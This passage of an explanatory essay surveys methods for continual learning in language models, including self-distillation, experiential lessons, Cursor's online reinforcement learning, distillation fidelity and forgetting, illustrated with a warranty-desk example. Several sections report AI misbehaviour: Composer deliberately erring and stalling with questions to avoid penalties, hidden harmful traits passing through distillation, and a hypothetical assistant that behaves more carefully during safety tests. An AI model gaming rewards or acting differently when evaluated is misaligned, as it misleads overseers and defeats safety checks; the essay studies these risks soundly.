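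### New skills and new facts

For the main tests, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about seven billion weights, on three skills. They compared SDFT with ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the demonstrations. "Re-invocation" adds distillation from the original model after fine-tuning and is meant to restore abilities that fine-tuning has damaged. DFT weights parts of the demonstrations differently so that they act more like the model's own answers. Each cell below gives the score on the new task, then the average on six tests of earlier abilities.

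| Method | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| Fine-tuning and re-invocation | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| DFT | 54.8 / 60.2 | 64.2 / 60.8 | 36.2 / 64.0 |
| SDFT | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

SDFT had the best score on every new task and lost at most one point on earlier abilities. A single model trained with SDFT on the three skills in turn kept the earlier ones, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning each skill declined once training on the next began.

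SDFT depends on how well a model can use a demonstration in its context. On the chemistry questions, a model with three billion weights did worse with SDFT than with ordinary fine-tuning, one with seven billion did four points better, and one with 14 billion did seven points better. SDFT also helped when the demonstrations gave answers without reasoning. Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 31.2% on the medical questions before training. Ordinary fine-tuning on these demonstrations shortened its reasoning and lowered its score to 23.5%, while SDFT raised the score to 43.7%.

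The researchers tested whether the method can teach facts by using Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the model could not have seen in its original training. GPT-5 wrote questions and answers about them. Some test questions were indirect, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | Fully correct answers | Correct answers to indirect questions |
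|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 0% |
| Further training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| No training, but the right article in the context | 91% | 100% |

SDFT did nearly as well as giving the model the right article, but the teacher's context contained both the article and a finished answer. When the teacher had only the article, the share of fully correct answers fell from 89% to 75%. A company that has files but no worked answers can therefore expect worse results from the method.

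Looking things up may also remain better for exact figures. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, describes Synapse, a method from Georgia Tech in which a second model writes training material about invented future events. One Llama model reached 73.67% accuracy with Synapse, compared with 63.32% with one of the best alternatives. But the updated models were sometimes worse at recalling exact numbers, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and searching a database worked better for these.

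SDFT needs about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and takes four times as long, because the student writes its answers during training. The student can also copy the teacher too closely. Some students began answers with "Based on the text…" although they had been given no text. Ignoring the first few tokens of each answer during training mostly stopped this.

All the experience in these experiments came from prepared demonstrations and documents. The chemistry demonstrations were GPT-4o answers that matched the known correct result. The student therefore learned from a stronger model's successes, whereas the warranty clerk had to find out for herself that the desk was making a mistake. Shenfeld and colleagues list user conversations and demonstrations by non-experts as subjects for future work.

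### Lessons from a model's own attempts

Ye and colleagues replaced the expert's demonstration with lessons the model wrote for itself. In one experiment, the model Qwen3-8B attempted a mathematics problem and then, without being told whether its solution was right, wrote down a general lesson that might help with others. One such lesson was to fix one position when counting circular arrangements. After ten problems, it had a list of lessons. A frozen copy of the model with the list in its context then served as the teacher, while the student practiced on new problems without the list.

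The model solved 75.0% of test problems before training, 77.6% with a list of lessons in its context and 79.7% after distillation. Ye and colleagues think the distilled model could outperform the model with the list because it practiced on problems that were not used to write the lessons. But they saved the distilled model every two steps during training and reported the version with the highest test score. This favors the distilled model, so its lead of about two points over the model with the list is uncertain.

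They also used Frozen Lake, a game in which a player has to cross a small grid without falling into a hole. They removed the rules from the instructions, so the model had to work them out by playing. A small model's success rate rose from 6.3% to 20.2% with lessons in its context and to 26.5% after distillation. The lessons were not always right. One was that the letter H marks a wall, when it actually marks a hole, but this can still help because the player has to avoid the square either way.

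A third group of experiments used prepared instructions for answering medical questions and recognizing unsafe messages. One small Llama model answered 59.4% of the medical questions correctly without the instructions, 66.4% with them, and 76.3% after being trained to answer without them.

A month later, much the same team turned the procedure into a repeating loop. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, assume that a company cannot reach its customers' computers and that customers rarely give scores. It receives only a written record of what the model did and what happened next. The loop works as follows:

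1. The deployed model does its work, and the company collects the records.
2. The model reads the records one at a time, together with the lessons so far, and adds new lessons to the list.
3. A frozen copy with the lessons in its context becomes the teacher. The student receives the beginning of a recorded session and writes its own next response, which the teacher corrects through nearly the same loss as before.
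4. The company deploys the trained student, which produces the next set of records.

Because the student writes only one response at a time, the company can train it without running the customer's software. On Frozen Lake, a small model's success rate rose from 7.3% to 23.8% with lessons in its context, and to 31.1% after training. It rose further in later rounds, and by the third the model's responses were about 30% shorter. The researchers always kept the version from the last training step, so these results don't have the earlier paper's selection problem.

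Writing the lessons down was essential. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the model succeeded 7.5% of the time before training. Training raised this to 21.4% when the teacher had the lessons as extra material, but only to 7.8% when it had the raw records. For the warranty desk, this suggests that training on old claims may achieve little unless a person or a model call first works out what they have in common.

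How much the lessons helped also depended on which model's games they came from. The small model reached 31.1% with lessons from its own games but only 22.7% with lessons from a larger model's games. Ye and colleagues had likewise found that putting a larger model's lessons in a smaller model's context could lower the smaller model's score. Notes are easier to move between models than weights are, but a model may not benefit much from lessons that suited another.

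Dong, Ye and colleagues present the loop as a way to learn from real deployment, but they tested it only on the two simulated games. The model got immediate, accurate feedback after every move on whether the player had hit a wall or fallen into a hole, whereas at the warranty desk most customers never appeal, and those who do may take weeks. The researchers had also hidden the rules, so some of what the model learned would normally have been in its instructions. Still, this is the closest of the distillation methods to learning on the job, because the model acted, learned from the results, and then acted again.

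### Training during sleep

Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, propose going further and changing the network itself, so that its blocks of weights update at different speeds. A fast block might update 16 times while the slowest updates once. Fast blocks can learn new material quickly, but later material soon overwrites it, so they need a way to pass on what is worth keeping.

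They suggest that the model alternate between active periods, when it receives new data, and periods of "sleep", which have two stages. In the first, consolidation, the procedure switches on unused weights in a slower block and distills into them what a faster block has learned. A smaller version of the model teaches a larger one, the reverse of usual distillation. The extra weights are meant to make room for new knowledge without damaging the old. In the second stage, "dreaming", the model generates its own practice material and uses reinforcement learning to rehearse what it has recently learned.

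Behrouz and colleagues tested the idea on prepared tasks, such as learning new facts, learning from a few examples and learning several tasks in succession, and report that the results support it. The design mainly addresses where new knowledge is stored, and it still depends on what the model receives while active. Dreaming about warranty claims could help a model practice comparing valves with drawings once it has learned how, but could not reveal that a supplier's labels are wrong.

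### Products that learn from their users

The clearest cases of learning from real use come from Cursor, the company whose Tab model suggests edits to programmers, and they mainly use reinforcement learning. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how accepting or ignoring a suggestion becomes a reward. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept with probability p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

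0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

At the time, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions stayed almost the same, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The model had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion. That is useful to programmers, but it is a much narrower skill than a new employee learns in six months.

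*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the company's similar training for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns their reactions into rewards, updates the weights and tests the new version for serious losses of ability. A cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions in a day. When it compared versions of Composer 1.5 on real users, the model's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and delays fell by 10.3%.

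The effects are modest, and the company did not publish the underlying rates or the number of updates behind them. But the first measure is a good one because it includes users who never complain. This is like inspecting valves from customers who accepted a refusal.

Composer also found ways to earn rewards without doing better work. At first, the company discarded any example in which the model had tried to use a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make such errors on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, because this let it avoid a penalty. Later it began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The company had to correct the rewards in both cases.

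All of Composer's users share one model, so the training can teach it what programmers generally like but is less suited to teaching it the habits of one laboratory or warranty desk. Patel considers learning such habits the main advantage of a human employee. Jackson and colleagues write that Cursor is exploring versions for particular organizations.

Cursor has also used a form of self-distillation in a product, Composer 2.5, which it released in May 2026 (Chowdhry, 2026, in *Cursor*). *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that a reward for a long task contains little information about any one mistake, since the task may involve hundreds of steps. So if the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, the training program inserts a short reminder at that point, listing the available tools. The model with the reminder becomes the teacher for that step alone, and the student learns to choose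 a valid tool without being reminded.

A foreman who corrects an apprentice at the moment of the mistake does much the same. Cursor doesn't report how much the reminders helped on their own, and it doesn't describe the corrected tasks as users' own work. So the company has retrained products on real use and has used self-distillation in a product, but these are different procedures.

### What people expected of 2026

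In August 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said there was some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Others expected it to take longer. Ilya Sutskever, who cofounded OpenAI, agreed with Patel that it was a serious obstacle. Andrej Karpathy, another founding member of OpenAI, thought a solution was perhaps three to five major papers away.

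Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on the subject, argued that a system that learns as people do would have to collect its own training data from whatever it encounters, work out which problem it is trying to solve, and add what it learns without overwriting old memories. Online experiential learning partly meets the first condition, since the model produces its own records, and SDFT makes progress on preserving old memories. People still decide what the model should practice in both methods, so the second condition remains largely unmet.

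The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports on a November experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights received those weights, some graded mathematics answers and a programming workspace without training tools. It could edit the weights directly and test itself up to 20 times before deciding whether to submit the change. In eight sessions under the main procedure, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Because every session began from the original weights, the improvements did not accumulate. Three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves. Nobody was known to have repeated the result.

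On the published evidence, Douglas's prediction had not come true by late 2026. Developers still usually froze a model's weights at release, as Mint described in October, and Patel still could not get a model to learn his editing work. But "satisfying" is a vague standard, and AI companies may have better methods they have not published. Amodei's more cautious claim has held up better, because fairly simple changes to training have reduced forgetting in small models.

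The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, by contrast, had predicted that models could transform the world even if they never learned continually. If GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, as Patel says, then models can achieve remarkable results without learning on the job, at least in mathematics.

### Information and computation

Self-distillation and iterated amplification both train a student model to match a teacher, which is the same model with some advantage. In self-distillation from experience, the teacher is usually a single call to the model with extra information, such as a demonstration or a list of lessons. In iterated amplification, the teacher gets the same question as the student but uses more computation to answer it.

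Because of this difference, more calls and lists of lessons correct different mistakes. More calls cannot help with the two pump companies whose claims look identical, but a list of lessons from each company can. A list of lessons may not help much with a question that requires hundreds of separate steps, unless someone has already done the steps and written down the result.

Some experiments have a little of both. In the mathematics experiment by Ye and colleagues, the model wrote lessons from its own solutions without being told whether those solutions were right. It received no new facts, so its advantage came mainly from its computation on earlier problems, as in amplification. When GPT-4o writes a demonstration, the student gains from the stronger model's skill as well as from the information in the answer.

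The two methods could be combined, with the job supplying the information and the tree working out what follows from it. The pump company's monthly loop might then run like this:

1. The company collects claims, appeals and the results of inspecting a random sample of returned valves.
2. A tree of calls compares these records, looks for patterns and writes a short list of lessons. The company checks the lessons against inspected valves that the tree has not seen.
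3. With the approved lessons in its context, the tree works out an answer to each of a new set of claims.
4. A single call receives a claim, the lessons and the tree's answer, and acts as the teacher. The student receives only the claim, writes its own answer and learns from the teacher's probabilities.
5. The company tests the student and deploys it.

The fourth step is needed because a tree produces a finished answer, while SDFT needs a teacher that can judge each token of the student's answer. The step places the tree's answer in one call's context, where it serves as a demonstration. The experiment with Wikipedia articles gives some reason to expect this to work, since adding a finished answer to the article raised the student's score by 14 points. GPT-5 wrote those answers, whereas here the tree would. The experiments by Shenfeld, Ye, Dong and their colleagues did not test this combination.

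In a round with 1,000 claims and four calls per tree, the third step would take 4,000 calls. The student would then write 1,000 answers and the teacher would read them. The second step could take more compute, because the tree might have to compare many records to find the few that belong together. But it would do this only once a month, and every later call could use the result.

An overseer would also help decide what the model should learn. The company's records show that 37 of 40 customers gave up after a refusal. A system that learned only from costs could learn to refuse every doubtful claim, just as Composer learned to ask questions when it should have been writing code. If the lesson is first written on a list, an overseer can read it and strike it out before it gets into the weights.

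## Errors, forgetting and inspection when know-how is copied

Even if an overseer has approved every lesson on the list, the next model may not learn the lessons exactly as written. The tree may apply a lesson wrongly in some of its answers, or the student may copy correct answers badly. Training can also damage abilities unrelated to warranty claims. Firms have similar problems when they copy a working plant, and some have developed strict methods to prevent them.

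### One percent, many times over

Suppose that each call in a tree makes a mistake 1% of the time, independently of the others, that nobody checks the results, and that any mistake spoils the final answer. An answer that rests on N calls is then wrong with probability

1 − 0.99^N.

This is about 4% for four calls and 70% for the 121 calls in the supplier question. After distillation, producing the answer takes less compute, but the answer is no more reliable, because a model that copies the tree perfectly also copies its mistakes.

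Real trees may do better, because a wrong delivery time deep in the tree will often not change the final decision. Training can also remove scattered mistakes, because a student that sees many similar questions tends to learn the most common answer.

The usual remedy is to do the work more than once. If three calls handle each step and the majority decides, a step goes wrong only when at least two of the calls are wrong, which happens about 0.03% of the time. The 121-step answer is then wrong 3.5% of the time, but it takes 363 calls.

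Christiano proposed building a version of this, called reliability amplification, into iterated amplification. He worried less about slips than about a copy that stops trying to help the user. In his scheme, three copies discuss a question, each proposes an action, and each then votes for all the proposals it approves of. If each copy has a small probability ε of failing in this way, the probability that two of the three fail is only about 3ε². It is more common for just one copy to fail, and the vote then helps only if the two good copies are better than chance at recognizing good proposals.

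Voting is cheaper when developers combine it with distillation. In each round, three separate teams, each an overseer with three calls, could answer the same question, and the next model would learn the majority's answer. One training answer would take 12 calls instead of four, however large a tree the model had come to replace. With the same 1% error rate for the overseer and the starting model, the results would be:

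| Round | Calls in the tree that the new model matches | Wrong answers without voting | Wrong answers with voting in every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 13 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 40 | 33% | 0.07% |
| 4 | 121 | 70% | 0.04% |

With voting, errors become rarer because each new model is a more reliable helper than the last.

These figures depend heavily on mistakes being independent, but calls with the same weights tend to rely on the same labels. Voting can even increase the error rate. If each call independently misreads a blurred photograph 60% of the time, the majority of three will be wrong 65% of the time. Distillation can also turn a mistake that the tree made once by chance into the student's regular answer.

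Christiano saw other limits. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks at random. The copies will rarely agree, and if those with good answers cannot recognize other good answers, the bad answer will still be chosen 1% of the time. In longer tasks, each copy may have its own plan, so choosing one copy's first step commits the group to a plan that the others may be unable to continue. Discussion also leaves less time for the work. He thought the gain in reliability could plausibly be worth the lost time, but he was not certain.

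A check against outside evidence can catch mistakes that all the calls share, so one clerk who compares the valve with its drawing may be more useful than another hundred votes about the label.

### Students that disagree with their teachers

The table also assumes that each student copies its teacher perfectly. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tested students' fidelity, or how closely their predictions match their teachers', and distinguished it from accuracy. A student that is right 90% of the time may make different mistakes from its teacher.

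Given enough examples, a very small network trained by distillation to recognize handwritten digits chose the same answer as a teacher of the same design more than 99% of the time. But when Stanton and colleagues used larger networks to sort photographs into 100 categories, student and teacher agreed on fewer than 80% of new photographs, even though they again had the same design. When the teacher was a group of five networks, the highest agreement was 86%. Students that had learned from a completely different teacher often agreed with the original teacher nearly as well, so much of the agreement came from both giving the correct answer.

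A lack of examples explained only part of the gap. In one experiment, the student matched its teacher on only 79% of the examples it had trained on, and training more than 16 times as long raised this to 83%. A perfect match was possible, because the student could have had the same weights as the teacher. Stanton and colleagues therefore started some students from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. Students still matched the teacher poorly after training when its share of the mixture was 25%, but matched it on nearly 100% of examples when its share was 37.5%. Starting from the teacher's untrained weights didn't help.

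This is encouraging for self-distillation, because the student starts with the teacher's weights and has to learn only the effect of the extra context. A company that wants to move its know-how to another developer's model has less reason for optimism.

When teacher and student had the same design, poor fidelity sometimes made the student more accurate because it failed to copy some of the teacher's mistakes. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that students never matched their teachers completely, but that on small datasets the students that agreed most with their teachers gained most from distillation. A disagreement between the pump company's old and new models is therefore a reason to check the claim, but it doesn't prove that the new model is wrong.

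Distilled language models also resemble their teachers in some ways and differ in others. In *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026), distillation raised the similarity in meaning between a student's answers and its teacher's from 0.79 to 0.86 for one family of models and from 0.81 to 0.87 for another. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) reports that an agent's tool-use habits became more like those of its teacher, a Claude model, with similarity rising from 0.59 to 0.72, and slightly less like those of a model that had not taught it. But *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) found that a coding agent taught by another Claude model used all the same kinds of action as its teacher while sharing only about a fifth of the teacher's more detailed patterns of tool use. That fraction was nearly the same whether the agent succeeded or failed.

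A model can change in ways that its accuracy score does not show. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites earlier studies in which compressing a model changed its social biases without affecting the usual scores. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that developers should report any losses in a student that matter for its intended use, even when its score has held up. For example, a new warranty model might pay the right share of claims but assign much higher confidence to its wrong decisions, and so stop passing doubtful cases to a clerk.

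### Why training on one thing damages another

A firm loses skills that its people stop practicing, whereas a model's file can sit unused for years without losing anything. But a model can lose skills when a developer trains it on something new. Training on warranty claims, for example, changes the same weights the model uses to read labels, write letters and do arithmetic. The weights change in whatever direction improves its answers about claims, and nothing in that training shows whether its arithmetic has become worse. Researchers call this loss of earlier skills catastrophic forgetting.

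How much earlier ability a model loses depends on how the developer trains it. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, taught language models mathematics, chemistry and tool use, and taught a robot model to pick up a can. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. At the same level of skill on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier ability.

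To find out why, they trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones, accepting any even digit as a correct answer to a picture of an even digit. Suppose the network is shown a 4 and assigns 90% to "4", 5% to "0" and 5% to "9". It can solve the task by dropping "9" and keeping its other answers in proportion, at about 95% for "4" and 5% for "0". Reinforcement learning tends to find solutions like this because it strengthens correct answers that the network already gives. Fine-tuning might instead use examples that label every even digit "0". The network would then have to shift its probability from "4" to "0", even though "4" was already correct, and this larger change would do more damage elsewhere.

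Shenfeld and colleagues measured the change with

D = average over new-task questions x of Σ π₀(y | x) log [ π₀(y | x) / π(y | x) ],

where π₀ gives the old model's probability for each answer y and π gives the new model's. D is zero if the answers haven't changed. In the small network, D accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 58% at most. In the language models, D accounted for 71%. When the researchers fine-tuned the small network on the correct answers closest to what it already did, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. So the size of the change in behavior seems to matter more than the name of the training method.

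A developer can measure D without testing the model on everything it learned earlier. But Shenfeld and colleagues could not explain why a large change on one task disrupts others, and they did not test the largest models.

### How much protection self-distillation gives

In experiments by its inventors, SDFT improved both new and old abilities, but later comparisons were less favorable. In *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026) trained two models on five tasks in 1,200 runs, varying how the teacher corrected the student. Two tasks contradicted what the models already knew. One used base-nine arithmetic without identifying the base, and the other rotated the compass points by 90 degrees.

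Most versions of self-distillation kept more old ability than fine-tuning did for the same gain on the new task. Fine-tuning usually reached the highest score on the new task, but its scores on general tests fell by 3 to 21 points. Zuin and colleagues conclude that SDFT's claimed advantage holds for the balance between learning and forgetting, but not for each separately.

They also found that the teacher should change during training, but not too quickly. When the teacher moved 25% of the way toward the student after every step, one of the models finished no better at any of the five tasks than before training. The student was then learning from a teacher that had already picked up the student's mistakes.

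When a task contradicted what the model had learned, having the teacher write the practice answers raised scores by a median of 8 points with almost no extra forgetting. A student that treats labels as correct will rarely start an answer by questioning one, so it gets little practice in writing what should follow. The pump company might therefore do better to have the teacher write some comparisons with the drawing.

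In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) report a case in which SDFT protected old abilities but failed to teach the new one. They trained an eight-billion-weight Llama model to use tools, and compared SDFT with their own method, in which the student follows the expert's answer but learns the teacher's probabilities at each word.

| Method | Tool use | Average on five general tests |
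|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 66.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 64.0% |
| SDFT | 35.1% | 66.0% |
| The new method by Zhu and colleagues | 67.0% | 64.8% |

With another model, SDFT improved tool use but reduced the score on an instruction-following test from 41% to 17%. Researchers who compare their own method with a rival may not find the rival's best settings. Still, these results and those of Zuin and colleagues suggest that developers can't take low forgetting for granted.

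Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, give a mathematical explanation of why self-distillation can forget less. They describe reasoning as a route through a network of steps, most of them routine and a few decisive. In their model, the teacher's hint includes only the decisive steps, so self-distillation changes the student's behavior only there. Fine-tuning on a complete worked answer changes every step along the route. If an earlier task needed a different choice at one of the routine steps, fine-tuning overwrites that choice. Because self-distillation changes fewer steps, it also leaves some of the student's original mistakes in place.

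The proof assumes that related tasks never need different decisive steps from the same point. A warranty desk would break this assumption if it had to trust one supplier's label and doubt another's in claims that otherwise looked alike. Uemura and Suzuki also trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on algebra and then on probability. Self-distillation preserved the model's algebra skills, while fine-tuning damaged them. This result fits the theory, but it is only one small test.

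### A teacher who already knows the answer

The clerk found the misprint because she stopped to ask whether the label could be wrong. Self-distillation may weaken this habit in models. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) studied models that reason at length before answering, and gave the teacher a full worked solution to each mathematics problem. All five models trained this way got worse at competition mathematics. The smallest model's score fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, a relative loss of 17%, and the least affected model's score fell from 61.2% to 60.4%.

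The smallest model's score rose to 39.2% when it learned from a larger model that had seen only the problem, so learning from a teacher was not harmful in itself. The score fell to 35.0% when the larger model also had the solution. Training used equally short answers in both cases, so their length alone cannot explain the difference.

Kaur and colleagues suggest that a teacher model with access to the answer has little need to hesitate. It assigns low probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe", even where the student is about to catch a mistake, and the student learns to use them less. When the larger teacher had the answer, the student used "wait" about a third less often in its reasoning. The losses were largest when the models had room for long reasoning, which is when going back over earlier steps is most useful.

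Kaur and colleagues did not prove that fewer doubts caused the lower scores, and they did not test models learning one task after another. SDFT had improved a reasoning model's answers to medical questions, so the harm probably depends on the task and on what information the teacher gets. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less damage than giving it the full solution. Cursor's reminders may also be safer because they are short and apply only where the model has made a mistake.

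The risk for the pump company is that a model learns to handle swapped digits but becomes less likely to question other odd labels. A test of only known misprints would show only the improvement.

### Copying a plant exactly

Firms that copy their own operations also have to decide which differences matter. Sidney Winter and Gabriel Szulanski studied this problem in businesses that grow by opening many similar outlets (*Replication as Strategy*, 2001). Even the managers of a successful outlet only partly understand why it works. If they change a detail that looks unimportant, they may find out too late that it mattered, so it is safer to keep a working outlet as a template and compare each copy with it. In a 2002 article for managers, Szulanski and Winter advised firms to improve a copy only after it works as well as the original.

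The "Copy Exactly!" policy at the chipmaker Intel was a strict version of this rule. Intel's engineers had previously adjusted processes when moving them to new factories, where production was often worse than at the original site. Under the new policy, they had to copy everything that might affect a process, unless copying was impossible or a change had an overwhelming advantage. They also compared the factories at several stages, from the supplies going into a machine to the tests on finished chips, and investigated any differences.

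A developer who duplicates a model's file easily meets Intel's standard. Distillation is more like building a factory with different machines and comparing only the finished chips. Two models may make the same decision on every claim in a test, even if one's decisions are based on the valve and the other's on the supplier's name. Their decisions will differ only when the supplier corrects its labels.

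Firms also have an advantage because they can replace people one at a time. If one of four clerks leaves, her three experienced colleagues can notice when her successor starts to skip a check, so a mutation of the kind Nelson and Winter describe usually begins in one job. A new model takes over every call at once. If it has lost the ability to handle one kind of claim, it mishandles every such claim from the first day, and no calls still use the old model for comparison.

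The company can keep the old model to check the new one. Suppose it gives both models the same 1,000 recent claims and their answers differ on 30. A clerk can read those 30 and decide which model was right. The company can then send a tenth of new claims to the new model and repeat the comparison before it sends the rest. A firm can't make this comparison between a clerk who left last year and her successor. But the method finds only differences between the two models. If both rely on a misprinted label, they will agree, so someone still has to inspect a sample of valves.

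### Traits that nobody wrote down

A manager can ask a clerk why she refused a claim, but the clerk may not know, and much of what a claims desk does rests on understandings that none of its members has ever stated. Researchers have far better access to a model, since they can read every weight, stop a call halfway and repeat it a thousand times. But they still can't generally find the rule about valve 4781 among billions of weights, or establish that no other rule was copied with it.

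Reading the training material can also fail to reveal what a model will learn from it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and then had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain list and trained another copy of the original model on the rest, which showed no visible sign of the preference. When asked for its favorite animal, the new model chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

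Harmful traits passed on in the same way. Learning to write insecure computer code had made one teacher hostile in other conversations. Cloud and colleagues also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from this teacher's lists, but the student still gave harmful answers to about 10% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for the original model.

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different original models. Cloud and colleagues proved a related result for networks that start from the same weights. If the teacher has moved a short way from those weights, a small enough training step toward any of its outputs also moves the student toward the teacher, or at least not away from it, even when the outputs are unrelated to the trait. A student that shares its teacher's origin is therefore more likely to pick up traits that nobody meant to teach.

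Suppose the pump company finds that its model has begun to treat some customers unfairly. It goes back to last month's version and, to keep the useful lessons, retrains it on the faulty model's correct answers about valves. The unfairness might return even if a clerk approved every answer. It would be safer to have the older model write the training answers using the written list of lessons, because none of them would then come from the faulty model.

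New clerks also pick up habits that nobody meant to teach them, but they do so by watching people, so an observer has some chance of noticing those habits too.

### Safety tests for a model that keeps changing

If nobody can read a model's traits from its weights or its training answers, developers have to rely largely on testing its behavior. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that this works because developers now freeze a model before testing it. People then use the same model that passed the tests. If its weights kept changing during use, a safety report would describe a version no longer in use.

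The essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from its users. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them. Other users object, often with good reason, when it refuses a request, and it gradually learns to refuse less. It might also learn to recognize the formal style of a safety test and behave more carefully during tests than elsewhere. All of this can happen without anyone attacking it. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes the same weights as later training does, so catastrophic forgetting can affect its refusals as well as its arithmetic.

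The essay's scenarios are hypothetical, and according to the essay, continual learning has not yet reached the most advanced models at scale. Cursor's Composer comes close to continual learning. The company still trains, tests and releases separate versions, but it can do so several times a day. An outside institute that needs weeks for its tests could not examine each version before the next one replaced it.

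The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests keeping records of what a model learns, separating the parts that may change from those that should stay fixed, and retesting the model whenever it has moved too far from the version that passed. A measure like D could help define "too far". But D predicted average losses on general tests well, and a model might change little on average while starting to answer one dangerous question. The essay also expresses hope that researchers will learn to check directly whether the mechanisms behind a refusal are still intact, but says that tools for following such mechanisms through training do not yet exist.

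It contrasts a harmful document, which a company can delete, with a harmful pattern in the weights, which nobody knows how to remove reliably. If the company has kept the last version of the model that passed its tests, it can still restore that version, but it loses everything the model has learned since. The pump company would then need its written list of lessons to teach the older version about the misprint again.
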